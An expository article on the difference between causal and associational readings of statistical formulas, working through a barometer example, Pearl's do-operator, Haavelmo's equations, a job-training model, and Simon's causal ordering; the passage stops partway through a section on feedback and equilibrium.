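# Causal and associative models: what a formula says about mechanisms and what it says about probabilities

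## Two kinds of statement a formula can make

An associative model describes which values of several quantities occur together, and how often. A causal model describes how one quantity responds when something outside the system sets another. Scientists write both kinds in the same notation, so a reader often cannot tell from the formula alone which kind it is. The difference matters when someone wants to act on the formula or apply it under new conditions.

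The usual illustration is a barometer, whose needle shows air pressure. A low reading is good evidence that a storm is coming, and a storm is good evidence that the reading was low beforehand. But pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. Druzdzel and Simon (2013), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, a paper that dates from 1993, used this example to show the limit of a purely probabilistic model. Such a model can forecast the weather from the barometer very well, but it cannot predict whether tampering with the barometer would change the weather. The answer is obvious for a barometer, but less so in their other example, where eating products high in cholesterol is associated with heart disease and a government considers banning the products. From the association alone, the government can predict that people will consume less cholesterol, but not what will happen to heart disease.

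### The barometer in numbers

Suppose an observer records three variables for 1,000 days: air pressure (low or high), the needle (low or high) and the weather that follows (storm or no storm).

| Air pressure | Needle | Days | Of these, days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 190 | 114 |
| low | high | 10 | 6 |
| high | low | 40 | 2 |
| high | high | 760 | 38 |

Dividing every count by 1,000 turns the table into a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of values. A conditional probability, P(y|x), is the share of cases with x that also have y. The needle stood low on 230 days and a storm followed on 116 of them, so P(storm | needle low) is 116/230, about 50%. The probability of a storm is 6% after a high reading and 16% over all days.

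The prediction also works in reverse, since the needle stood low before 72.5% of the storms and on only 14% of the other days. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains, by the definition of conditional probability, if one event raises the probability of another, the second always raises the probability of the first. Comparing these probabilities therefore cannot show which event causes the other, or whether either does.

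Where the outcome is an amount, the corresponding notion is the conditional expectation, E(Y|X = x), the average of Y among the cases in which X equals x. If each storm brings 20 mm of rain and all other days stay dry, the average is 10.1 mm after a low reading and 1.1 mm after a high one. A regression is a formula that tracks such averages as closely as its form allows. With N = 1 for a low needle and N = 0 for a high one, it comes out as

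rain = 1.1 + 8.9 N.

This equation correctly summarizes the 1,000 days. Under this associational reading, it describes the joint distribution of quantities as they occur. Under the causal reading, it states how rain responds when someone sets N from outside, which is false because pushing the needle does not produce 8.9 mm of rain.

The 8.9 mm comes from the air pressure, which affects both the needle and the weather. A common cause that makes two quantities vary together is called a confounder. On low-pressure days, a storm followed on 114 of the 190 days when the needle stood low and on 6 of the 10 when it stuck high, which is 60% in both cases. On high-pressure days, the figure is 5% for both needle positions. Once the pressure is known, the needle gives no further information about the weather. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this by saying that the pressure "screens off" the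 needle from the weather.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

A mechanism is the part of a system that determines one quantity from the others that act on it. The example has two mechanisms. One is inside the barometer and turns pressure into a needle position, correctly 95% of the time. The other is in the atmosphere and turns pressure into weather. An intervention sets a variable from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it as overriding whatever normally governs that variable while leaving the processes that determine all the other variables unchanged. Setting the needle with a finger is an intervention because it overrides the barometer's mechanism and doesn't affect the atmosphere.

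The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for such an act, and P(y|do(x)) for the probability of y when someone holds X at x. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper that dates from 1994, also gives a rule for getting from one kind of probability to the other when the causal structure is known. Keep only the cases with the chosen value, and divide each by the probability that the old mechanism would have produced that value. For a needle held low:

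- On low-pressure days the barometer shows "low" with probability 0.95, so the 114 storms become 114/0.95 = 120.
- On high-pressure days it shows "low" with probability 0.05, so the 2 storms become 2/0.05 = 40.

Together that makes 160 storms in 1,000 days, so P(storm | do(needle low)) is 16%, the ordinary frequency of storms, whereas P(storm | needle low) was 50%. The division corrects for selection, because a working barometer reads low mostly on low-pressure days, while a finger can push the needle low on any day.

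Observing a value and setting it can give the same probability. Nothing else in this small model acts on the pressure, so it is exogenous (fixed outside the modelled system). If someone could set the pressure low, storms would follow on 60% of days, just as they do when it is low naturally. The two statements still make different claims. Their agreement depends on the assumption that no confounder links pressure and weather, which the table cannot confirm.

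For linear formulas the gap has a simple expression, which Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, set out in the language of economics. Let Y = βX + U + ε, where β is the effect of X on Y, U is an unobserved confounder and ε is independent noise with mean zero. Then

- when X happens to be x, the expectation of Y is βx + E(U|X = x);
- when someone fixes X at x, the expectation of Y is βx + E(U).

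In a large sample, the regression slope approaches β + cov(X,U)/var(X), where the covariance, cov, measures how much X and U vary together, and the variance, var, measures how much X varies. For the needle and the rain, β is zero, so the second term accounts for the entire 8.9 mm. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 8.9 more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.

Ordinary probability can express an intervention without a new symbol if we enlarge the model. Once we add a variable for the person who meddles with the barometer, P(storm | someone is pressing the needle) is an ordinary conditional probability. Pearl grants that decision analysts work this way, but complains that they must then foresee every possible action and give each its own variable. His own construction is close to theirs. It attaches to each variable a switch that is either idle or forces a value,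 and conditions on the switch. Heckman and Pinto do something similar with a hypothetical copy of X that varies independently of everything X does not cause. But someone has to decide what the switch disturbs and what it leaves alone, and that decision is the causal assumption, which the data from the original 1,000 days do not supply.

### Where the distinction came from

Heckman and Pinto trace this contrast to Gustav Fechner, who in 1851 separated "causal dependency" from "functional relationship", and to a footnote by the statistician Udny Yule in 1895. The American geneticist Sewall Wright developed the first working method, to find out how far heredity determined the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Using what biologists knew about inheritance, Wright drew a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and gave each arrow a number, the path coefficient, for the strength of that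 influence. To get the correlation between two variables (a measure of association that ranges from −1 to 1), the method multiplies the coefficients along each path that connects them and adds the products. In the barometer example, only one path connects the needle and the storm, and it runs from the needle back to the pressure and on to the storm. Its coefficients are 0.855 and 0.600, and their product, 0.513, is the correlation between needle and storm in the table above.

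Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, dates the invention of the method to 1918 and reports Wright's 1920 results for a randomly mated group. Heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation in pattern and irregular development for 57.5%, which left almost nothing for the environment that litter-mates share. Wright gave the general account in his 1921 paper "Correlation and Causation". Statisticians mostly ignored it. Karl Pearson, who dominated the field, held that causation was only the limiting case of a perfect correlation.

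Some writers still want to keep path analysis but drop its causal language. *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) argues that path analysis is a statistical procedure akin to multiple regression, and that its causal content comes entirely from outside the mathematics. The paper is right about where the causal content comes from, and Wright said the same. Dropping the causal language is harder to justify, because the arrows affect the calculation. Dong notes that reversing a single arrow in the guinea-pig diagram changes the equations, and therefore the coefficients, even though the correlations stay the same. Without causal premises, there is no reason to prefer one set of coefficients to the other.

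Economists came to the problem from the side of policy. In 1941 Jakob Marschak, asking the Rockefeller Foundation for money, distinguished a "meteorological" type of inference, which forecasts events nobody controls, from an "engineering" type, which estimates what a government measure would do. Bjerkholt (2010), in *The "Meteorological" and the "Engineering" Type of Econometric Inference*, quotes the application, which warned that the regression coefficients for the two tasks often differ numerically. Marschak wrote it to hire Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist who in 1943 published the demonstration. It starts from two equations that hold at once,

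y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random disturbances with variances σ₁² and σ₂². One would expect a to be the slope of the regression of y on x. Haavelmo showed that the slope is (bσ₁² + aσ₂²)/(b²σ₁² + σ₂²) instead. Put a = −1, b = 1 and equal variances into this, and the slope is zero: in the records, x and y show no correlation at all. Yet if someone takes control of x, the second equation drops out, the first stays in force, and y falls by one unit for every unit added to x. This is the barometer turned round, an effect without an association.

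According to Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, the coefficient a is the slope of E(Y|do(x)), the response in an experiment that the economist has in mind when writing the equation. Haavelmo also showed how to compute the result of a policy. If a government adjusts its spending to hold national income constant, one changes the equation that determines income and leaves the equations for consumption and investment as they are. In 1953, Herbert Simon showed how a system of equations can imply a causal ordering of its variables. Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified Haavelmo's step in 1960 by deleting the controlled variable's equation, and in the 1990s Pearl and others applied the deletion to diagrams by removing the arrows that point into that variable. The symbol do(x) appeared in a 1992 paper by Goldszmidt and Pearl, though Pearl also wrote set(x)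 for a while.

Haavelmo's successors disagree about his framework. Heckman and Pinto hold that it needs none of Pearl's special rules and that it can represent mutual dependence, as in the two equations above, while diagrams without loops cannot. Both sides accept that fixing a variable and conditioning on it are different operations.

### Four questions to ask of a formula

A reader might find the barometer equation, rain = 1.1 + 8.9 N, in a notebook that doesn't explain where it came from. Four questions determine how the reader may use it. They are best asked in this order, because each answer limits the possible answers to the next question.

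1. What does it claim? The equation may summarise days on which nobody touched the needle, or it may promise rain to whoever moves it. The symbols are the same in both cases, so the answer has to come from the words around them or from knowledge of the system.
2. Which variable depends on which? Algebra allows anyone to solve the equation for N and obtain the needle from the rain. Whether either form describes a mechanism, and in which direction that mechanism runs, is a separate matter.
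3. How far does it hold? At a place where the pressure is low on only 50 days in 1,000, the same barometer under the same atmospheric mechanisms gives a 32.5% chance of a storm after a low reading, down from 50%. The equation fails there although no mechanism has changed.
4. What evidence could show it? Another 1,000 days of watching the needle and the rain would test the summary. To test the promise of rain, someone would have to move the needle, or else record the pressure as well and give grounds for believing that no other common cause is at work.

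## Writing out what an equation claims

In the equation y = bx + e, the number b relates x to y, and the error term e contains everything left over. People who write this equation may mean any of three things, each true under different conditions.

- As a conditional expectation, it means that Y averages bx among the cases in which X happens to equal x. It is true if this holds for every x that occurs, so that e averages zero at each of them. Nothing follows about cases in which someone changes X.
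- As a structural equation, it describes a mechanism. *Causal programming* (2018) reproduces Pearl's definition, which refers to an ideal experiment. Someone sets X to x, and may also set any other variables except Y. The equation is structural if Y then equals bx + e, with an e that does not depend on the values chosen. Nobody needs to be able to run this experiment, but the equation is false if running it would give a different result.
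- As a constraint, it means that no case occurs in which x, y and e have values that break the equation. This has content only if someone can measure e separately. Otherwise e is just a name for y − bx, and the equation holds whatever b is.

A warehouse's stock equation is an example of a constraint. The closing stock y equals the opening stock x plus e, the day's deliveries minus sales, so b is 1. This holds every day, whatever anyone does, and so does x = y − e. But an owner who adds 100 crates to the opening stock can't conclude that the closing stock will rise by 100, because the manager may respond by ordering less.

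### A worked example

Suppose a town offers job training. X is the number of hours a person attends, Y is the person's later income and Z is motivation, each measured in some unit as a distance from the average. Two structural equations describe the system:

X = Z + U

Y = X + 2Z + V

U stands for other reasons to attend, such as living nearby, and V for other influences on income. Z, U and V are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An hour of training adds one unit of income. Motivated people attend more, and they would earn more than others even without the training.

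What is the average income of people who attended x hours? By the second equation it is x + 2E(Z|X = x), since V averages zero whatever X is. Z and U contribute to X in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it, and E(Z|X = x) is x/2. Hence

E(Y|X = x) = x + 2(x/2) = 2x.

The regression formula gives the same slope. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 3Z + U + V, so cov(X,Y) = 3 + 1 = 4, var(X) = 2, and the slope is 4/2 = 2.

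Now suppose the town decides how many hours each person attends. The equation X = Z + U drops out and X = x replaces it. Nobody's motivation changes, so Z still averages zero, and

E(Y|do(x)) = x.

Both answers are averages of the same expression, x + 2z, with different weights. Lemberger and Oblin (2020), in *Reconciling Causality and Statistics*, rewrite the division used for the barometer as a weighted average. They average Y at each combination of X and its direct causes, then weight these averages by how common each value of the causes is in the whole population. Weighting instead by how common each level of motivation is among people who attended x hours gives 2x.

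The reverse question, about X given Y, has three candidate answers. Take a person whose income is 11 units above average.

- Inverting the line y = 2x gives x = y/2, or 5.5 hours.
- Regressing X on Y gives a slope of cov(X,Y)/var(Y). The variance of Y is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the answer is 4y/11, or 4 hours.
- If someone sets the person's income to 11, the equation for Y drops out and X = Z + U stays in force. The mean of X remains 0.

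The first two differ because a regression line minimises the errors in the variable it predicts. The slopes 2 and 4/11 multiply to 8/11, the square of the correlation, and they would be reciprocals only if every point lay on a line. Bollen and Pearl (2012), in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, allow a user who only wants predictions to invert the line. Here the inverted line predicts X with a mean squared error of 0.75, against 0.55 for 4y/11. Their main point is that inversion fails for the causal reading, because any effect of Y on X needs its own structural equation. In this example, Y has no effect on X.

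### The error term

The following three equations hold for every person in the town, as substituting Z + U for X confirms:

Y = X + (2Z + V)

Y = 2X + (Z − U + V)

Y = 3X + (V − 2U)

Each has the form y = bx + e, with the error term in brackets. They are equally good as constraints. The one with b = 2 is the regression, and its error has a covariance of 1 − 1 = 0 with X. Least squares (the usual method of fitting a regression) always gives the slope that makes this covariance zero, whatever the data, so the zero is not a finding about the town.

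Pearl's ideal experiment gives b = 1. If someone sets X to x, income becomes x + 2Z + V. For the equation with b = 2 to stay true, its error would have to become 2Z + V − x, which depends on the chosen x. With b = 3, the error would have to become 2Z + V − 2x. The error stays the same for every x only when b = 1, where it is 2Z + V.

This structural error has a covariance of 2 with X. Bollen and Pearl explain that the error in a regression is a human-made quantity that depends on how good the prediction is, whereas the error in a structural equation stands for real factors that the analyst left out. *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling* (Pearl, 2011) makes the same distinction. Saying that a structural error is independent of X is therefore a claim about the world. Here it would be the false claim that motivation has no bearing on who attends. In his paper on Haavelmo,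 Pearl quotes an economist who wrote in 1980 that assumptions of zero covariance generally reduce to definitions, because nobody can observe the error terms. That is true of the regression error, Z − U + V, but not of the structural error, 2Z + V.

When the claim is false, b keeps its meaning, but an ordinary regression no longer estimates it. In the town, the coefficient is 1, but the least-squares estimate approaches 2 as the sample grows. Pearl complained on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2000), that writers on structural models confuse the meaning of a coefficient with the meaning of its estimate. Other methods may still recover the coefficient. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl 2013, dating from 1995) describes one that Wright's circle used in the 1920s. It needs a variable that affects X and is independent of the structural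 error e. In this example, U is such a variable. Multiplying Y = bX + e by U and averaging gives cov(U,Y) = b·cov(U,X), which here is 1 = b·1.

The causal equation also predicts income less accurately. Predicting that income equals x gives a mean squared error of 5, compared with 3 for 2x.

The associational reading can also be false, because zero covariance doesn't guarantee that the error averages zero at every x. If Y were exactly X², with X normally distributed around zero, the regression line would be flat and its error uncorrelated with X, but the conditional expectation of Y would be a parabola. Observations of X and Y are enough to reveal this mistake, unlike a mistake in the causal reading.

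The equation with b = 3 causes trouble for anyone who defines the error loosely as "everything else that affects Y". The statistician David Freedman warns in *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* that this common description creates difficulties. If "everything else" means Z and V, raising X by one hour while holding them constant raises income by 1. If it means U and V, an extra hour with them held constant can only come from greater motivation, and income rises by 3. The ideal experiment avoids this ambiguity because it specifies what someone does to X.

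### Why the form of an equation cannot settle its meaning

Druzdzel and Simon conclude that the concept of a structural equation is "not mathematical, but semantic". An equation is structural if it describes a single mechanism that is active in the system, and there is no formal way of determining whether it does. The training example supports them. Each of these three systems produces exactly the same joint distribution of X and Y:

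| Structural equations | Mean of Y after someone sets X to x | Mean of X after someone sets Y to y |
|---|---|---|
| X = Z + U; Y = X + 2Z + V | x | 0 |
| X exogenous with variance 2; Y = 2X + independent noise with variance 3 | 2x | 0 |
| Y exogenous with variance 11; X = 4Y/11 + independent noise with variance 6/11 | 0 | 4y/11 |

Someone who records only attendance and income will find E(Y|X = x) = 2x and E(X|Y = y) = 4y/11 in all three cases, however many people they record. Measuring more variables or running an experiment can narrow the choice among the three, which can't be done by inspecting the formula.

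Druzdzel and Simon make the point with a model of road deaths. Let d be the percentage of drunk drivers, a the frequency of accidents and m the share of people in accidents who die:

d = ε₁, a + C₁d = ε₂, m + C₂a = ε₃,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and the ε's are error terms. Adding the first equation to the third gives m + C₂a + d = ε₁ + ε₃. If this sum replaces the first equation, the system has the same solutions as before, although no mechanism links all three quantities directly.

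The replacement causes a problem once a law makes seat belts compulsory. In the structural system, the analyst adds a term C₃b for belt use, b, to the equation for deaths and leaves the other equations unchanged, so drinking and accidents stay the same. In the altered system, m appears in two equations, and it isn't clear which to change. If the analyst adds C₃b only to the third equation, subtracting that equation from the sum gives d = ε₁ + C₃b, which would mean that wearing seat belts changes the number of drunk drivers.

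For the same reason, a system of structural equations contains more information than its solution. The solution for income in the town, Y = 3Z + U + V, gives each person's income correctly, but X no longer appears in it, so it can't be used to work out what happens when someone sets X. In the 1995 paper, Pearl names two properties that separate structural equations from ordinary algebra, autonomy and asymmetry. Autonomy means that each equation stays in force when others change. Asymmetry means that a change in a variable on the right carries over to the variable on the left, but not the other way round. Because the equals sign expresses neither property, Bollen and Pearl suggest the assignment symbol of programming languages, y := bx + e. That would tell readers what the author means, though it would not make the equation true. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) attributes some of the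 confusion to authors who were reluctant to make explicit causal statements.

That the difference is semantic does not make it a matter of taste. Druzdzel and Simon note that one can expose the clutch of a car, touch its plates, and press the pedal to show what the mechanism does. Freedman's examples show how far two equations of one form can differ in this respect. By Hooke's law, the length of a spring under a moderate weight x is a + bx plus measurement error, and students confirm it by hanging weights on springs. In 1899 Yule fitted an equation of the same kind to English poor relief. For London districts between 1871 and 1881 it was

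change in paupers = 13.19 + 0.755 (change in relief ratio) − 0.022 (change in old people) − 0.322 (change in population) + error,

with every change in per cent. The relief ratio compares the number of people on relief outside the poorhouse with the number inside. Yule concluded that outside relief caused poverty, and then in a footnote told readers to take "due to" as "associated with".

Nobody had set the relief ratios to see what would follow. Efficient administrations may have both built poorhouses and reduced poverty, and a parish facing a sudden rise in paupers may have put off building. The coefficient was 0.755 for one decade and 0.324 for the next. Freedman doesn't consider such a change fatal in itself, but he asks how coefficients that don't exist apart from the data could predict the results of an intervention that changes the data.

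### Other languages for the causal reading

Structural equations are one of several ways to write a causal claim. Many statisticians prefer potential outcomes, a notation that dates from Jerzy Neyman's work in 1923 and that Donald Rubin developed from 1974. Yₓ denotes the value Y would take for a particular person if X were x. A woman in the town with Z = 1, U = 0 and V = 0 attends for one hour and earns 3. She would have earned 2 with no training and 4 with two hours, so her potential outcomes are Y₀ = 2, Y₁ = 3 and Y₂ = 4, but only Y₁ can be observed. For people in general, Yₓ = x + 2Z + V, which remains from the structural model after deleting the equation for X.

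Freedman's response schedules are close to this. A schedule lists how person i would respond at every level of treatment, Yᵢ(x) = a + bx + δᵢ, where δᵢ is a random error. Each person receives one level, and we observe only the response at that level. In Freedman's view, a regression has causal meaning only because the analyst assumes such a schedule. To estimate b by regression, the analyst must also treat the levels as if they had been assigned at random, which they were not in the town.

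The statistician Philip Dawid wants causal inference without potential outcomes. His decision-theoretic approach uses an indicator much like Pearl's switch and compares the distribution of Y in two regimes, one where X arises naturally and one where someone sets it. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) accordingly interprets the coefficient of a linear structural equation as the rate of change of E(Y|X ← x), where the arrow marks a value that someone has set. The analyst has to argue for the assumptions behind this in each problem.

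Each language has its own way to state that no confounder links X and Y, and in the town every version is false:

| Language | Statement that there is no confounding | Why it fails in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Structural equations | The error term is independent of X | The error contains 2Z, and X contains Z |
| Potential outcomes | Yₓ is independent of X | People who attend more would earn more at any x |
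| Response schedules | δᵢ is independent of the level nature chose | Nature gave more hours to motivated people |
| Decision theory | Y has the same distribution given X = x, whether x arose naturally or someone set it | The mean of Y is 2x in one regime and x in the other |

Dawid objects to potential outcomes because nobody can observe Y₀ and Y₁ for the same person, so no data can show how the two are related. In the structural model, an hour of training raises everyone's income by exactly one unit, so Y₁ = Y₀ + 1. If instead Y₁ = 1 − Y₀, Y₁ would have the same distribution, because Y₀ is distributed symmetrically around zero. An experiment that gives an hour of training to some people and none to others therefore could not distinguish the two assumptions, yet under the second, about 41% of people lose income by attending.

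Bollen and Pearl accept the fact behind this objection. They say that y = bx + e, read as a structural equation, involves three assumptions: the effect is linear, no other variable in the model affects Y once X is held constant, and the effect is the same for every individual. Controlled experiments can test the first two but not the third. How much this matters depends on the question. The distributions that Dawid allows are enough for a town that wants to raise average income, but a court that asks whether this woman would have earned less without the training needs the joint distribution of Y₀ and Y₁.

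Researchers also disagree about whether potential outcomes and structural equations differ in substance. Pearl, in an interview on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, calls them logically equivalent, since a theorem in one is a theorem in the other, but not equivalent as tools for building a model. Aliprantis (2015), in *A Distinction between Causal Effects in Structural and Rubin Causal Models*, finds a further difference, which arises because economists use "structural equation" in two senses. The weak sense requires the equation to describe what happens when someone manipulates the treatment alone, and the strong sense requires it to hold also when someone manipulates any other variable except the outcome.

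The equation Y = X + e, with e = 2Z + V, is structural in the weak sense. Whether it is also structural in the strong sense, that of Pearl's ideal experiment, depends on whether motivation (Z) counts as a variable in the model. If it does, a course that raises motivation by one unit adds 2 to income at the same X, so the analyst has to write Y = X + 2Z + V. Leaving a variable out of a strong structural equation therefore implies that it has no direct effect, whereas leaving it out of the notation Yₓ does not. The proofs of equivalence still hold, because the missing assumption can always be added to the potential outcomes. But a reader who translates an equation from one language into the other has to check whether its author made that assumption.

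### Structural models as summaries of covariances

Some statisticians reject the causal reading altogether. Bollen and Pearl quote Paul Holland, who wrote in 1995 that the only meaning he had ever found for y = a + bx + ε was as a description of the conditional distribution of y given x. Richard Berk argued in 2004 that a system of several equations represents only a set of conditional distributions, and that adding equations brings researchers no closer to cause and effect. Similar doubts spread among users of structural equation modelling, which fits systems of such equations to data. In 1987 the psychometrician Bengt Muthén advised researchers to stop using terms like cause and effect, and several textbooks came to prefer names such as "covariance structure".

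Berk is right that fitting the equations cannot supply their causal content, since the three systems in the earlier table all fit the data equally well. Bollen and Pearl reply that the method was designed to start from causal assumptions, not to derive causes from associations. It combines those assumptions with data to estimate effects and to test what the assumptions imply about the data. The strongest assumptions are those that leave something out, by setting an effect to zero or declaring two error terms uncorrelated. An analyst in the town who assumes that the error is uncorrelated with attendance gets an effect of 2, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the assumption being true.

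In the 2011 chapter, Pearl therefore wants every result stated in the form "if these assumptions hold, then this effect follows", and gives little weight to overall tests of fit. He imagines a model with two claims, that barometer readings cause rain and that the average age in Los Angeles is above three. Data on ages could refute this model and do not, but that is no evidence that barometer readings cause rain. A good fit supports a causal conclusion only if the conclusion depends on the part of the model that the test could have refuted.

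Holland's position is harder to maintain. In the town, Y = X + e is true as a structural equation, while E(Y|X = x) = x is false. On Holland's reading the equation is wrong, though everyone who sets X will find that it holds. The economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth argued over this point in 1992. Goldberger interpreted the term ax in Haavelmo's equation as the expected value of Y if x were fixed. Wermuth answered that it could not mean that, because it differs from E(Y|X = x). Pearl thinks both were right by their own standards, because the coefficient corresponds to no property of the joint distribution and Wermuth accepted only meanings that do.

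Freedman observes that some researchers fit these models only to get a compact description of a covariance matrix. The objection does not apply to this use, because describing the matrix requires no assumption about what happens under intervention. Holland's reading is adequate here, as long as nobody bases advice on the coefficients.

Moneta and Russo, in *Causal models and evidential pluralism in econometrics*, try to give each kind of model its place. They compare associational and causal models in three respects:

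| | Associational model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Guides the choice of variables | Also covers the causal context, theory and institutions |
| Assumptions | Statistical | Statistical, plus causal and other assumptions from outside statistics |
| Method | Infers a distribution from data and tests hypotheses about it | Forms causal hypotheses and tests their consequences |

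Their example is the Engel curve, which relates a household's spending on a good to its income. As a regression, it describes how spending varies with income across the households in a survey, and one could equally regress income on spending. A government planning a tax reform needs to know how spending will respond when incomes change, and the regression may change under the reform. Economists therefore add a theory of how consumers behave, usually that they maximise their utility, and choose the version that best matches the observed curves.

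Moneta and Russo call a causal model an "augmented" statistical model, in which some of the associations can be interpreted as causal relations. Their description fits the town if someone has measured motivation. The regression of income on attendance and motivation then has coefficients 1 and 2, and the causal model keeps these numbers and also interprets them causally. If nobody has measured motivation, the regression of income on attendance has coefficient 2, but the structural coefficient is 1, so no causal interpretation of the 2 would be correct.

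## Deciding which variable depends on which

Newton's second law, F = ma, relates the net force on a body to its mass and acceleration. It can be rearranged as m = F/a or a = F/m. But pushing a trolley harder raises its acceleration and leaves its mass unchanged. *Causal programming* uses this example to distinguish equality from assignment, which the symbol := makes explicit. The three forms are equivalent as equalities, but as assignments they differ in which variable depends on the others, and only a := F/m fits the trolley.

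Spreadsheets work by assignment. If one cell contains the formula F/m, typing a new force into another cell changes the result, but typing a number over the formula doesn't change the force or the mass.

*Causal programming* chooses a = F/m by appealing to common intuition. Schölkopf's more systematic method, in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), is to write a differential equation with the rate of change alone on the left. Acceleration is the rate of change of velocity v, so dv/dt = F/m, and after a short time dt the velocity is v + (F/m)dt. The present force and mass therefore determine the velocity a moment later, though Bertrand Russell objected that under such laws the future determines the past equally well.

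Other systems reverse the roles. A motor that drives a load along a preset path fixes the acceleration, so a heavier load needs more force. For Druzdzel and Simon, F = ma describes a single mechanism, and the system around it determines which variable depends on which. They compare the mechanism to a bridge truss, whose equations may describe only the points where it joins the rest of the bridge. The rest of the bridge determines what acts on what.

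### Simon's procedure

Simon's causal ordering, from 1953, derives the direction from a whole system of equations:

1. Write one equation for each mechanism and note which variables appear in it.
2. Choose the exogenous variables and add an equation for each that sets its value. The system now needs as many equations as variables, and no group of equations may contain fewer variables than equations.
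3. Find the smallest group of equations that contains exactly as many variables as equations, and solve it.
4. Substitute the results into the remaining equations, and repeat from step 3 until no equations are left.

A variable depends directly on the variables whose values the analyst had to substitute before solving for it. F = ma is one equation with three variables, so the analyst has to choose two of them as exogenous:

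| Exogenous | Solved for | A system of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| F and m | a | Someone pulls a loaded trolley with a chosen force |
| m and a | F | A motor drives a load along a preset path |
| F and a | m | A worker pulls with constant force and adds sand until the trolley reaches a target acceleration |

Even the mass can respond to the force, but only because the worker adds a mechanism that an ordinary trolley lacks.

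Druzdzel and Simon's model of road deaths, described earlier, shows the procedure at work on several equations. With invented numbers for the percentage of drunk drivers (d), accidents per 1,000 drivers (a) and the percentage of people in accidents who die (m), it might be

- drinking: d = 5
- accidents: a = 10 + 2d
- deaths: m = 2 + 0.1a.

Only the drinking equation contains a single variable, so the analyst solves it first. With d = 5, the accidents equation has one unknown left and gives a = 20. The deaths equation then gives m = 4. The causal ordering is d → a → m. A change in drinking affects all three variables, but a change in the constant of the deaths equation affects only m. If the model also includes seat-belt use, which is set by law, that variable is exogenous like d, and m depends on both seat-belt use and a.

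The rewritten version replaces the drinking equation with the sum of the drinking and deaths equations, m + d − 0.1a = 7. The solution stays the same, but every equation now contains at least two variables and every pair of equations contains all three, so the analyst has to solve the whole system at once. The procedure therefore gives no order among the three variables.

The numbers also show how far the rewritten system can mislead an analyst about a seat-belt law. If belts lower the constant in the deaths equation from 2 to 1, the prediction depends on which equations the analyst changes:

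| Equations changed | Drunk drivers (%) | Accidents per 1,000 | Deaths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system: deaths equation | 5 | 20 | 3 |
| Rewritten system: deaths equation only | 6 | 22 | 3.2 |
| Rewritten system: sum only | 4 | 18 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten system: both | 5 | 20 | 3 |

Changing both gives the right answer, but only someone who knows that the sum combines two mechanisms has a reason to do so.

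The ordering depends only on which variables appear in which equations, so an analyst can find it without knowing the coefficients or even their signs. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) proves that the ordering is unique and that a faster algorithm, which pairs each equation with a variable, always produces it. The method also works for large models. *Causal Mechanism-based Model Construction* (2013) describes a planning model by Simon and colleagues that derives its structure from the values of 50 exogenous variables. Engineers use a similar method in the modelling language Modelica, where they enter equations without a direction and software works out the order.

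### The ideal gas law in two containers

The ideal gas law, PV = NkT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of N particles of gas, where k is a constant. In a sealed container N does not change, so the equation has three variables. Suppose the gas fills 10 litres at a pressure of 100 kilopascals (kPa) and a temperature of 300 kelvin, and someone heats it to 360 kelvin.

- In a rigid vessel, the walls fix the volume and the heater fixes the temperature. The pressure rises to 120 kPa.
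- Under a piston that slides freely, the outside air and the weight of the piston fix the pressure. The volume grows to 12 litres.

The formula and the change in temperature are the same in both cases, but "heating raises the pressure" is true of the vessel and false of the cylinder because different quantities are held fixed from outside. The direction of dependence can also reverse within the rigid vessel. If a controller heats the gas until a gauge shows 120 kPa, the target pressure is exogenous and the temperature depends on it.

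Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, ask how to model gas in a rigid vessel when nothing is known about its surroundings. With structural equations, the modeller has to write the law twice, as P := NkT/V in case someone sets the temperature, and as T := PV/(Nk) in case someone sets the pressure. Setting both removes both equations, so the model allows 200 kPa at 300 kelvin. The gas in this 10-litre vessel can reach that state only if its volume or amount changes. They therefore treat the law as a constraint that holds under every intervention, so that the impossible combination has no solution.

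### Feedback and equilibrium

In the cylinder, the gas pressure equals the outside pressure only when the piston is at rest. Heating the gas first raises its pressure, which pushes the piston outward until the pressure falls back. The equation "inside pressure = outside pressure" is thus an equilibrium equation, which holds once the system has settled. Modellers obtain such equations by setting every rate of change in a system of differential equations to zero.

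Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2014), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, show what this step loses, with masses joined by springs. Take two masses on a line between walls at positions 0 and 3, connected to each other and to the walls by three equal springs, with friction that eventually stops all movement. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be their positions. When both masses are at rest, the forces on each must cancel:

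- mass 1: 0 = Q₂ − 2Q₁
- mass 2: 0 = 3 + Q₁ − 2Q₂.

The solution is Q₁ = 1 and Q₂ = 2. Each equation contains both positions, so Simon's procedure puts them in one group without ordering them. That is correct here, because each mass pulls on the other.

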